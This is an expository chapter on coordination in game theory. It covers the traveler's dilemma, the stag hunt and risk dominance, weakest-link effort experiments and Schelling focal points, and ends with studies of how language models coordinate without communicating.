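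Claims in the table fell along with the correlation, but this does not establish that players were responding to how closely their interests agreed, because raising R both reduces the correlation and strengthens each player's own incentive to undercut. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca separated these two effects in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* by varying each player's R independently. Raising only Lucy's R changes the correlation as much as raising only Pete's, so players who responded to the correlation would react equally to both. Instead, a change in a player's own R accounted for the whole effect of changing both, although raising the other player's R did reduce claims when a player's own R was low.

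Most experts don't choose the equilibrium either. In 2002, Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play Basu's original version against one another. One player would win a cash prize proportional to their average payoff. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, 3 chose the equilibrium claim of 2, 23 chose a number from 95 to 99, and 10 chose 100. The prizewinner averaged $85 per game. Claiming 2 against these opponents could earn at most $4 per game, so it was a poor choice even for a player who cared only about their own payoff.

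Basu accepts that altruism, habit and faulty reasoning explain much of this behavior, but thinks that clever and ruthless players would also make large claims. If Lucy expected Pete to choose something from 90 to 99, she would rule out 99, because 98 does at least as well against every number in that range. Pete could reason the same way, and together they would eliminate the whole range. So Basu can't specify which large numbers such players would choose without restarting the undercutting. In a reply to readers of Scientific American, he says the intuition in favor of large claims is right but still needs a better logic to support it. He suspects that the mistake is to assume common knowledge of rationality.

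## What happens when aiming for the best outcome is risky?

The two travelers can't settle on claims of 100 because each gains by undercutting the other. In a stag hunt, the best outcome is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by abandoning a partner who aims for it. Players may still avoid it, because anyone who aims for it alone gets less than she could have had for certain.

### The stag hunt

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces the game to Rousseau, who used it in 1755 when discussing the origins of the social contract. Two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

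| Stag hunt | Column: Stag | Column: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Column hunts stag with probability q, Row expects a payoff of 4q from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is better for her only if q is above 3/4. The game has one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. In a third, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and expects a payoff of 3, the same as hunting hare guarantees.

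A hunter who is sure of her partner loses 1 by going after a hare, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma who is sure that her partner will cooperate gains by defecting. Column therefore has no reason to fear Row's greed, but he may fear that she doubts him, or that she thinks he doubts her. A hunter who is 70 percent sure of her partner has good reason to hunt hare, because Stag would bring her only 2.8 on average. The obstacle is strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other players will do even when everyone knows the game.

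Concern for the partner helps more here than it did in Hi-Lo, where it left the threshold at one third. If both hunters valued each outcome by the average of their two payoffs, each would get 4 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 1.5 when they differ. Stag would then be the best response whenever q is above 3/8. These hunters need less confidence that their partner will hunt stag because they also count the harm of leaving a partner to hunt it alone. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, even though the hunters' payoffs are now identical.

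### Comparing the losses

Harsanyi and Selten's payoff-dominance principle favors Stag. They also defined risk dominance, a criterion that takes into account what a player loses by being wrong about the other. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the calculation for a game with two players and two actions. For each equilibrium, the amount one player would lose by changing only her own action is multiplied by the amount the other would lose by changing only hers. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

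When both hunt stag, each would lose 4 − 3 = 1 by switching, so the product of their losses is 1. When both hunt hare, each would lose 3 − 0 = 3 by switching, so the product is 9. Hare therefore risk-dominates Stag.

| Game | Products of losses | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Driving game | Left 1, Right 1 | Neither |
| Battle of the sexes | Action 2, Romance 2 | Neither |
| Hi-Lo | High 4, Low 1 | High |
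| Stag hunt | Stag 1, Hare 9 | Hare |

In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, the risk-dominant action is also the best response to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, Stag has an expected payoff of 2 and Hare has 3. If we changed the payoff for hunting stag alone from 0 to −100, both hunting stag would still payoff-dominate both hunting hare, but a hunter would need to be more than 99 percent sure that her partner would hunt stag for stag to be the better choice.

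The two criteria can't conflict in a common-payoff game with two players and two actions each. Suppose the better equilibrium pays M, the worse one pays m, and the two mismatches pay x and y. The products of losses are (M − x)(M − y) and (m − x)(m − y), and the first is larger because M is larger than m. Identical payoffs therefore make the best outcome the less risky one in these games, by this measure. In the stag hunt, where the players' payoffs are uncorrelated, the best outcome can be riskier.

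When the criteria do conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's theory puts payoff dominance first and so selects Stag.

### How slight doubts about payoffs can select the safe equilibrium

The theory of global games reaches the opposite answer without making risk dominance an axiom. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) prove that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies forces the players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

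In the stag hunt, for example, suppose a hare is worth θ to each hunter instead of 3, and θ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5. Each hunter estimates θ privately, with an error equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 expects more from a hare than from a shared stag, so she hunts hare whatever her partner does. If her estimate is below 0, she hunts stag whatever he does.

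A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 knows that her partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than hers, and that he hunts hare if it is higher. She can therefore expect company on a stag hunt at most half the time, so Stag is worth at most 2 to her and she hunts hare too. The same reasoning covers estimates a little below 4, down to about 3.85. A hunter who estimates 3.85 is then in the same position as the hunter who estimated 4, so the reasoning continues down to 2, where a half chance of a stag is worth as much as a hare. Two hunters who each estimate 3 will therefore hunt hare. The same argument in reverse, starting from estimates below 0, shows that hunters choose Stag for every estimate up to 2.

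Such small errors matter because each hunter must consider what the other might believe. A hunter who estimates 3 knows that a hare is worth at most 3.1, so she is certain that both would be better off hunting stag together. But her partner's estimate could be 3.2, and if it were, he would have to allow for hers being 3.4. After five such steps the chain reaches 4, where hunting hare is at least as good even if the partner is sure to hunt stag. Unlike the two drivers' chain of expectations, this one has a starting point, in games where a hare is worth that much. Both hunters know they aren't playing such a game, but this isn't common knowledge between them.

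According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a later version of the course, the theory's large applied literature in economics grew out of a 1998 paper by Morris and Shin, who used the theory to analyze speculative attacks on currencies. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, provided that higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. However, they find that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed, in which case only someone who knows those details can use the theory to predict a single outcome.

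If the argument describes how people think, they must reason through many steps. With the errors assumed here, ruling out Stag for a hunter who estimates 3 takes about a dozen rounds of elimination, far more than the four or so levels that Lewis thought realistic. Experimenters also disagree about how well the theory predicts behavior. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites two earlier experiments, from 2009 and 2014, as strong support for it, whereas *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* reports that private uncertainty about payoffs influenced players less than uncertainty about how many others were playing. Even when players behave as the theory predicts, they may not have reasoned this way, since a level-1 player also hunts hare.

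### Seven levels of effort

To study strategic uncertainty in larger groups, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a stag hunt with more players and more actions. Researchers call it the minimum-effort or weakest-link game. Crawford gives a full account of the design. The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who could not communicate. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7, and each player's payoff in dollars was

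0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

If everyone chooses 7, each gets 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60 = $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each gets 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 = $0.70. Here are some of the other possibilities:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

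Suppose the lowest effort among the other players is m. Each step of effort up to m raises the group's minimum and earns a player 10 cents, while each step beyond m costs her 10 cents without raising the minimum. Her best response is therefore m, and any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

A single doubtful member can change everyone's best response. In a group of 15, suppose 14 people are about to choose effort 7 but one will choose effort 1. Each of the 14 would get $0.10 by choosing 7 and $0.70 by choosing 1, so their best response falls from 7 to 1. The doubtful member isn't exploiting the others, since he gets only $0.70 himself and would have had $1.30 if he had trusted them.

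A player can have reason to choose low effort without knowing that anyone else will. Suppose each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability q and otherwise chooses 1. Effort 7 is better than effort 1 only if the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, q must be above 50 percent. With 14 others, q¹⁴ must be above one half, so a player needs to be more than 95 percent sure of each of them. For two players, all-7 and all-1 tie on risk dominance, because a player who switches alone from either outcome to the other effort level loses 60 cents. In any larger group, 7 is the riskier choice for a player who thinks each of the others is equally likely to choose 7 or 1.

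### Large groups and pairs

In the large groups of 14 to 16 members, efforts varied widely at first and then fell. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the lowest effort. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the players were choosing 1.

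The students had understood the game. In a second stage, the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never pay less than choosing a lower number. Now 84 percent chose 7 in the first round, and 96 percent by the fifth. When the cost returned, effort collapsed again, and within five rounds 84 percent were choosing 1. Having just seen nearly everyone choose 7 did not keep effort high, presumably because it showed only what people would do when high effort was free.

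Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 percent of the players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just seen a large group fail. Weber counts 12 of the 14 pairs as successful. When partners changed every round, effort levels changed without a clear trend.

Small size alone therefore doesn't explain the success of the fixed pairs. Crawford suggests that players in fixed pairs, unlike those in the other groups, chose partly to influence their partner's later choices. A player who chooses 7 against a partner who chooses 1 gives up 60 cents in that round, but if the partner responds by moving to 7, she gains 60 cents in every later round. Someone who will never meet the same partner again has much less to gain from giving up that money, and a player in a group of 15 would have to persuade everyone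 else at once.

Crawford also explains why changing partners didn't produce the collapse seen in the large groups. He simplifies the game to two effort levels, with a payoff of twice the lowest effort minus one's own. If people from a large population meet in random pairs, the higher effort pays better as long as more than half the population chooses it, so a few people choosing the lower effort don't change which choice is better. If the whole population plays a single game, one person choosing the lower effort makes it pay better for everyone else too.

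An experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, published in 1991, supports this explanation. Payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and players lost money by being far from the median in either direction. The equilibria again ranged from all-1 to all-7, paying each player $0.70 to $1.30. One doubtful member in a group of nine can barely move the median, and these groups did not fall to the lowest effort. With minor exceptions, they settled within five or ten rounds on the first round's median, which was often well below 7.

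Weber combines the 1990 results with those of later experiments that used variants of the same game. The table gives the lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding one person to a pair makes a large difference. The failure of groups of eight is less certain than it appears in the table, because the result comes from a few groups that played only five rounds. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) repeated the 1990 design for 30 rounds with eight groups of eight. Three groups kept the minimum at 7 from round 13 to round 24, while average effort quickly approached 1 in four of the other five. All three of the study's groups of 24 had a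 minimum of 1 in every round.

### Raising the return to effort

Researchers have since looked for ways to restore high effort when players can't talk or make binding agreements. The most obvious is to increase the reward for high effort. Suppose each player earns a dollars for each step of the group's minimum effort, and each step of a player's own effort costs b dollars. If the other players each choose either 7 or 1, a player prefers 7 when the chance that they all choose 7 is above b/a. With effort costing 10 cents per step, raising the return from 20 to 40 cents would lower this threshold from one half to one quarter.

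Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tried this with groups of four, described to them as employees of a firm whose output depends on its least hard-working member. The groups started with a low bonus for output and typically ended up at the lowest effort. A higher bonus then improved coordination, as we would expect from the threshold. But a large increase helped no more than a small one, which the threshold doesn't explain. When the experimenters later cut the bonus again, groups that had reached a higher effort generally stayed there.

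Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus increase works mainly as a signal. Every employee knows that the others have seen it too, so it gives them an occasion to raise their efforts together. Nearly all of them raised their effort when the bonus rose, whatever its size, and many who didn't at first did so in later rounds. Simply restarting the game didn't help. Groups that had been failing for longer responded less.

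### Starting small

Weber assembled 12 students for his experiment but started with only two playing, because groups of that size coordinate well. Payoffs were 40 cents lower than in the 1990 experiment. The other students joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine sessions, everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the group's minimum in every earlier round. In three other sessions, the newcomers had not seen the earlier minimums.

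| | Sessions | Lowest effort in the fourth round with 12 players | Players choosing 7 in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with 12 players | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grew, newcomers informed | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grew, newcomers uninformed | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Three of the nine informed groups kept their minimum at 7 as they grew from two players to twelve, which no group that began with twelve ever achieved. The uninformed groups all failed, and their minimum had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight players. They grew on the same schedules as some of the successful groups, so slow growth alone can't explain the success. A newcomer who has seen a run of 7s has reason to expect another, and the existing members know that she does.

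The method is not dependable. Three informed groups had already fallen to a minimum of 1 when the twelfth player joined. In one of these, the players seemed to wrongly conclude from experience that the minimum drops by 1 whenever the group grows, and several began lowering their effort in advance. The evidence is modest because there were so few sessions. Weber gets a p-value of about 0.1 when comparing the minimums of the informed groups with those of groups that started large. In a further experiment, he let a participant acting as manager decide when to add people. All four managers expanded too fast and saw the minimum drop, but two started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 at minimums of 6 and 7.

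### Choosing partners

Riedl and colleagues had more success by letting players decide whom to play with. In each round, players chose an effort level and named the group members they wanted to interact with. Two people interacted only if each had named the other. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among herself and her partners, and was multiplied by the share of the group she interacted with, so she benefited from having many partners as long as none of them chose a low effort.

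| | Average effort, partners fixed | Average effort, partners chosen | Average minimum, partners fixed | Average minimum, partners chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 | 4.00 | 6.85 | 2.93 | 6.27 |
| Groups of 24 | 1.78 | 6.83 | 1.00 | 5.41 |

In nine of the ten groups of eight with a choice of partners, the minimum reached 7 within ten rounds. The groups of 24 did almost as well, though there were only three such groups. By the later rounds nearly everyone was interacting with everyone else, so these players were in the same position as those who failed with fixed partners. Averaged over all rounds, players who could choose their partners earned about 45 percent more than those who couldn't in groups of eight, and 64 percent more in groups of 24.

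When players can exclude others, one doubtful member loses power over the group. In a group of 24, a player who chooses 7 while one other person chooses 1 gets 10 cents if she interacts with everyone. If she excludes that person, she gets 22/23 of $1.30, or about $1.24. She no longer has to protect herself by lowering her own effort, which sets off the collapse in a fixed group.

In the groups of eight, players dropped a partner in 38.5 percent of cases when that partner had made less effort than they had and was the weakest link among their partners, but in only 0.6 percent of cases when the partner had done at least as much as they had. Of the weakest links who were excluded, about 72 percent had raised their effort two rounds after the low choice. Dropping a partner reduced the excluding player's own earnings in the short run in about 52 percent of cases, so many players either were looking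 ahead or were willing to give up earnings to discipline a slacker.

None of this required an enforceable promise about effort, since anyone could still choose 1 in any round. But the players could avoid one another, which Riedl and colleagues point out employees can seldom do with their workmates in the short run. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave their groups and groups could merge, with larger groups offering higher returns. Most of the communities ended up with large groups at efficient effort levels, built around small groups that had established a norm of maximum effort and didn't panic when effort dipped.

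## How do people and language models match choices without communicating?

Members of a weakest-link group can see which outcome is best for everyone but fall short of it because they doubt one another. Two drivers on an unmarked road have a different problem. Left and right are equally good for both, so they can trust each other and still not know which side to take. People often solve such problems with information the payoff matrix leaves out, such as the options' names or what everyone is used to doing.

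### Schelling's questions

Schelling used a series of informal questions to show that people can match choices without communicating. In the best known, two strangers have to meet in New York City but can't arrange a time or place. The most common answer among a group of students was to go to the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon. The station offered no higher payoff than a library or a bar, but it was a traditional meeting place, so each student could expect a stranger to think of it too. A choice that helps players match without communicating because it stands out to all of them is called a focal point.

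Some of his questions added a mild conflict. In one, players A and B each name heads or tails and win only if they name the same side. Matching on heads pays A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails pays A $2 and B $3. Sixteen of the 22 people who answered as A chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 who answered as B, although B would rather match on tails. A random A and a random B from these groups would match about 58 percent of the time, or (16 × 15 + 6 × 7)/22².

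In another question, three players hold the letters A, B and C, and each writes down all three letters in some order. If the three lists agree, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the next gets $2 and the last gets $1. Nine of the 12 players holding A, 10 of the 12 holding B and 14 of the 16 holding C wrote ABC, even though that order pays C the least. Three players, one drawn at random from each group, would all write ABC about 55 percent of the time. If each had picked one of the six possible orders at random, they would have agreed one time in 36.

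Focal points can also settle how to divide something. Schelling asked people to claim part of $100. Under the rules, two players would each get what they claimed if their claims added up to no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, but 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

### What a label adds to the matrix

Suppose Row and Column each see the same four squares, shuffled separately, and win if they pick the same one. If the squares look identical, they can match only one time in four. If one square is red and the others are blue, the payoffs don't change, since a match on any square is still worth 1 to each player. But both players can now follow the rule "choose the red square", which picks out a single square however the squares are arranged. The rule "choose a blue square" leaves three options, so players who both follow it match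 only a third of the time.

| Four squares | Column: The red one | Column: A blue one |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: The red one** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: A blue one** | 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓ |

This is a Hi-Lo game. The color has turned a four-way tie into a game with a single best outcome, although both choosing blue is still an equilibrium, as both choosing Low was. The color helps only if each player notices it and expects the other to use it. If Row knows that Column is colorblind, she must again guess among four squares. Whether an option is salient therefore depends on the players as well as the options.

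In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) use four properties that earlier research identified as making an option stand out. It may be the only option with some feature, or the only one without a feature that all the others have. It may lie at the center of the set, or at an extreme. These properties can favor different options. People who have to match on a number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. If Row looks for an extreme and Column looks for the middle, they fail to match even though both rules are sensible.

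### Measuring agreement

In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran experiments like Schelling's under controlled conditions, with money at stake. They compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who were trying to match a partner. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* counts their work among several studies in which salient labels were very effective when all the equilibria paid every player the same.

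Researchers usually summarize such results with the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

c = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose ten people choose among five times of the week. Six say Saturday night, two say Friday lunchtime, one says Sunday night, one says Wednesday evening and nobody says Monday morning. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. Two of these people picked at random would match a little more than one time in three.

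Matching is easier when there are fewer options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. This normalized index averages 1 if everyone chooses at random and equals the number of options if everyone agrees. In the example it is 5 × 0.36, or about 1.8.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues used the index in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010) to investigate how people find a focal point. They ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. In each, participants saw sets of options under three instructions. When told to "pick", they simply chose an option. When told to "guess", they tried to name the option that a randomly assigned partner would choose. When told to "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as their partner.

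The three instructions help distinguish two theories. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players match because they share beliefs about which option people are drawn to before they start reasoning. Someone trying to coordinate should then choose much as she would when guessing. According to the theory of team reasoning, she instead looks for the rule that would work best if both players followed it, which may lead her to an option that few people like and few would guess, such as the odd one out.

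| Average normalized index | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In both cities, people who were only picking agreed little more often than chance. In Amsterdam, people agreed almost as rarely when guessing but much more often when trying to coordinate, so they must have been using something other than a shared belief about what people like. In Nottingham, most of the improvement had already appeared when people guessed. This fits the conclusion of Bardsley and colleagues, who found strong support for team reasoning in the Amsterdam experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the Nottingham one.

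One Nottingham question shows that people can agree more about what others will choose than about what they want themselves. The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. The normalized index was only 1.46 when people picked, because they wanted different things. It was 3.58 when they guessed and 4.33 when they coordinated, and in both cases the great majority chose money.

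The two experiments used different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that people in the two cities reason differently. It also hasn't settled which theory is right. Seven years later, *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) still described people's ability to coordinate on focal points as well established, but not the way they do it.

### When the payoffs pull apart

Schelling's players in both roles mostly chose heads, even though matching on heads paid one of them more. But they were answering hypothetical questions, and later research found that focal points can be much more fragile. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich concluded that even a tiny difference between the players' payoffs can make them fail to match much more often. In their pie experiment, for example, nearly everyone chose the odd slice under one set of payoffs, and hardly anyone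 did under another.

It is puzzling that a tiny difference in payoffs matters. Suppose that matching on heads pays Row $5.10 and Column $5.00, matching on tails pays Row $5.00 and Column $5.10, and failing to match pays nothing. Row does better with heads if she thinks Column is more than 49.5 percent likely to choose it, and Column does better with heads if he thinks Row is more than 50.5 percent likely to. If each is at least 60 percent confident that the other will choose heads, the ten cents shouldn't affect either choice.

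Level-k reasoning offers one explanation. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so if both sides pay the same, she has no reason to prefer one, and a slight inclination towards heads can decide her choice. Once the payoffs differ by ten cents, she chooses the side that pays her more, so Row says heads, Column says tails, and they fail to match. Two level-2 players also fail, because each expects a level-1 partner and chooses the side that pays the partner more, so Row says tails and Column says heads. On this account, the ten-cent difference prevents a match because it replaces the label as the basis for choosing.

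### Language models and the same questions

Language models learn about Saturday nights from text rather than experience, so the options that are salient to them might differ from those salient to people. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. They ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The models received the same three instructions as the people, but the "guess" and "coordinate" prompts described the partner as another language model. The main analysis pools the answers of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

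When told to pick, the pooled models agreed more than people did. Their advantage shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. In Amsterdam they still did about as well as people, but in Nottingham people did clearly better. The gap was largest on three questions. Asked to match on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Asked to match on a prize, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. The normalized index for that question was 2.71 for the models and 4.33 for people. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favored Florida by a large margin, whereas the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first.

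Always picking the first option works well if both players see the same list, but not if each sees the options in a different random order. Some models still justified picking the first option in their written reasoning by saying that another model would probably do the same.

This habit also complicates the comparison with people. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options, and each of the three lists it is given begins with a different option. Those three options then get 30 of the model's 90 answers each, and the model's normalized index is 5 × (3 × 30 × 29)/(90 × 89), or about 1.6. That is well above the 1.20 that people scored in Nottingham when picking, even though the meaning of the options had no effect on the model's answers. Shuffling the order for every run would have removed this effect. The models' high scores under "pick" are therefore weak evidence that they share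 a sense of what stands out.

Pooling different models has the opposite effect. If one model always answers "chocolate" and another always answers "money", each has an index of 1 by itself, but the index for their pooled answers is only about one half. The averages for single families are accordingly better. Here they are for the instruction to coordinate, with the plain prompt and with two prompts that were meant to help:

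| Average normalized index, "coordinate" | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, culture prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, culture prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Nottingham, "entirely different option" prompt | 2.18 | 2.29 | 1.69 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperformed single model families in Nottingham when guessing and coordinating, but by these averages the Llama models did better than people even with the plain prompt. The models therefore seem to have done worse than people in Nottingham at least partly because model families differ from one another. Those differences would matter most where agents from several developers have to work together.

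### More reasoning and a hint about culture

The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two, often wrote an increasingly elaborate rationale and then took the first option anyway. This is less surprising given Lewis's account of replicated reasoning, in which further levels of thought preserve whatever expectation a player starts with but can't create one.

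Thinking longer can also reveal too many ways for an option to stand out. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number among them, which few people would notice. The year 2000 is also unique, because the other four are consecutive.

The culture prompt described the model and its human partner as being from the same city, Nottingham or Amsterdam, and instructed the model to think about what the two of them would like to do or obtain. With this prompt, the pooled models did as well as or better than people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they nearly always chose Saturday night, and their normalized index rose to 4.74 out of 5. The prompt had less effect where the models couldn't identify the relevant piece of culture. It didn't help them with Florida, for example.

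The prompt may have supplied more than culture. It gave every model the same imagined person to stand in for, and it replaced an unfamiliar partner, another language model, with a familiar one. Either change could help models match even if they knew nothing special about Nottingham. One could test this by naming a different city and checking whether the models agree just as often.

### Matching people rather than one another

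The index measures whether the members of a group agree, but not what they agree on. When the prompt included advice to choose an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one of the five places outside the United States. Their normalized index for coordinating was then 2.86, close to people's 2.88. But people agreed on Florida, so a person and a model would usually have failed to match. With the same prompt, the models chose "win nothing" from the list of prizes because it was the odd one out, though hardly anyone trying to match with a stranger for money would choose it.

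Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's and comparing the mixed group's index with that of people alone.

| Change in normalized index when the model joins people, "coordinate" | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| "Entirely different option" prompt | 0.01 | −1.04 |
| Culture prompt | −0.09 | −0.49 |

With the culture prompt, the model coordinated almost perfectly with people in Amsterdam but still lowered agreement in Nottingham. These figures probably understate how hard it is for people and the model to coordinate, because in a group that is half people and half model, only about half of the possible pairs consist of a person and the model. The other pairs, of two people or two runs of the model, may agree perfectly well.

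The model did better alongside people in a game where distance provides a cue. In the Bargaining Table, two players occupy squares on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several disks, and each separately assigns every disk to one of the players. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, but if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Each player wants every disk, so this is a mixed-motive game, but giving each disk to the nearer player is a natural rule.

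Students playing one another earned a combined 51.5 points over a set of these games. When GPT-oss took one side against the students' recorded choices, the combined total was about 61. A program that gave each disk to the nearer player did better, with 66 or 76 points depending on which side it took. Two players who claimed everything for themselves would have lost 41.6 points between them.

### Copies of one model

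Two copies of the same model should have an easier time, since the same things presumably stand out to both. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 13 models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026). Two were hosted models, available only through their developers' servers: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The other 11 were much smaller open-weight models. In each game, two copies saw a payoff table with two to ten actions per player and knew that their partner was the same model. They played only once, could not communicate, and each gave a probability for every action.

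Matching choices is harder when a game is played only once, because players who can see earlier rounds may repeat whatever worked. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games with the full history in view, and their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. These rates aren't comparable with the one-shot results, both because the models could see earlier rounds and because the rates are averaged over six games, including matching pennies, in which one player tries not to match.

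In the one-shot games, the copies were generally good at matching. The hosted models did well in nearly every type of game. Several open-weight models also did well in games that rewarded choosing alike, and larger ones did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels so that a model with a habit of taking the first option would not appear to be coordinating. This works only if the two copies of the model see different rotations. If both see the same list and always take the first option, they will match every time. That might be a good way to coordinate in practice, but we couldn't infer from it whether the models reason about each other.

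### What it means to score "above Nash"

Sinishaw and colleagues express their results on a scale from −1 to 1. Let a be the two players' combined payoff, O the best combined payoff in the table and W the worst. N is the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the worst one in which both players use the same strategy. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is less.

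A score above zero means that the players did better than in the worst symmetric equilibrium, but they may still have been in an equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, the worst symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, in which the players' combined payoff is 4/3. If two copies both play Low, they get 2 between them and score (2 − 4/3)/(4 − 4/3) = 0.25. That score is "above Nash", even though both playing Low is the worse of the two pure Nash equilibria. In the driving game, two copies that both keep left get the top score of 1, and they too are in a Nash equilibrium.

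In the study's opening example, two models playing a version of battle of the sexes both choose A and get 3 and 2, instead of the 1.2 each they would expect in the mixed equilibrium. Neither would gain by switching alone, so they haven't beaten Nash equilibrium, but reaching one of the better equilibria without talking is still an achievement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so any score above zero comes from play outside equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, if both copies cooperate with probability p, their combined payoff is 2 + 4p and their score is p. Most of the models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, but they were not solving a coordination problem. Averaging these scores with those from the driving game would mix how well models find an equilibrium with how often they depart from one.

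### Games in which copies must differ

The hardest two-player games were those in which both players gain by choosing different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5, including Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B. In the simplest version, each player gets 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they are the same. A score of −0.5 means that the two copies of the model differ only a quarter of the time, as they would if both gave the same action a probability of about 85 percent. A model could have scored 0 by giving each action a 50 percent chance, which the answer format allowed.

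The hosted models did well in these games, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring at least 0.86. But two players who independently use the same strategy can differ at most half the time in the simplest version, which gives a score of at most 0. Different random seeds don't remove this limit, because the copies would still draw their strategies from the same distribution. So something must have distinguished the copies. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would be enough if the prompts included those numbers. But Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' failures to the lack of any player index. If the prompts did include the numbers, the better explanation is that the smaller models failed to use them.

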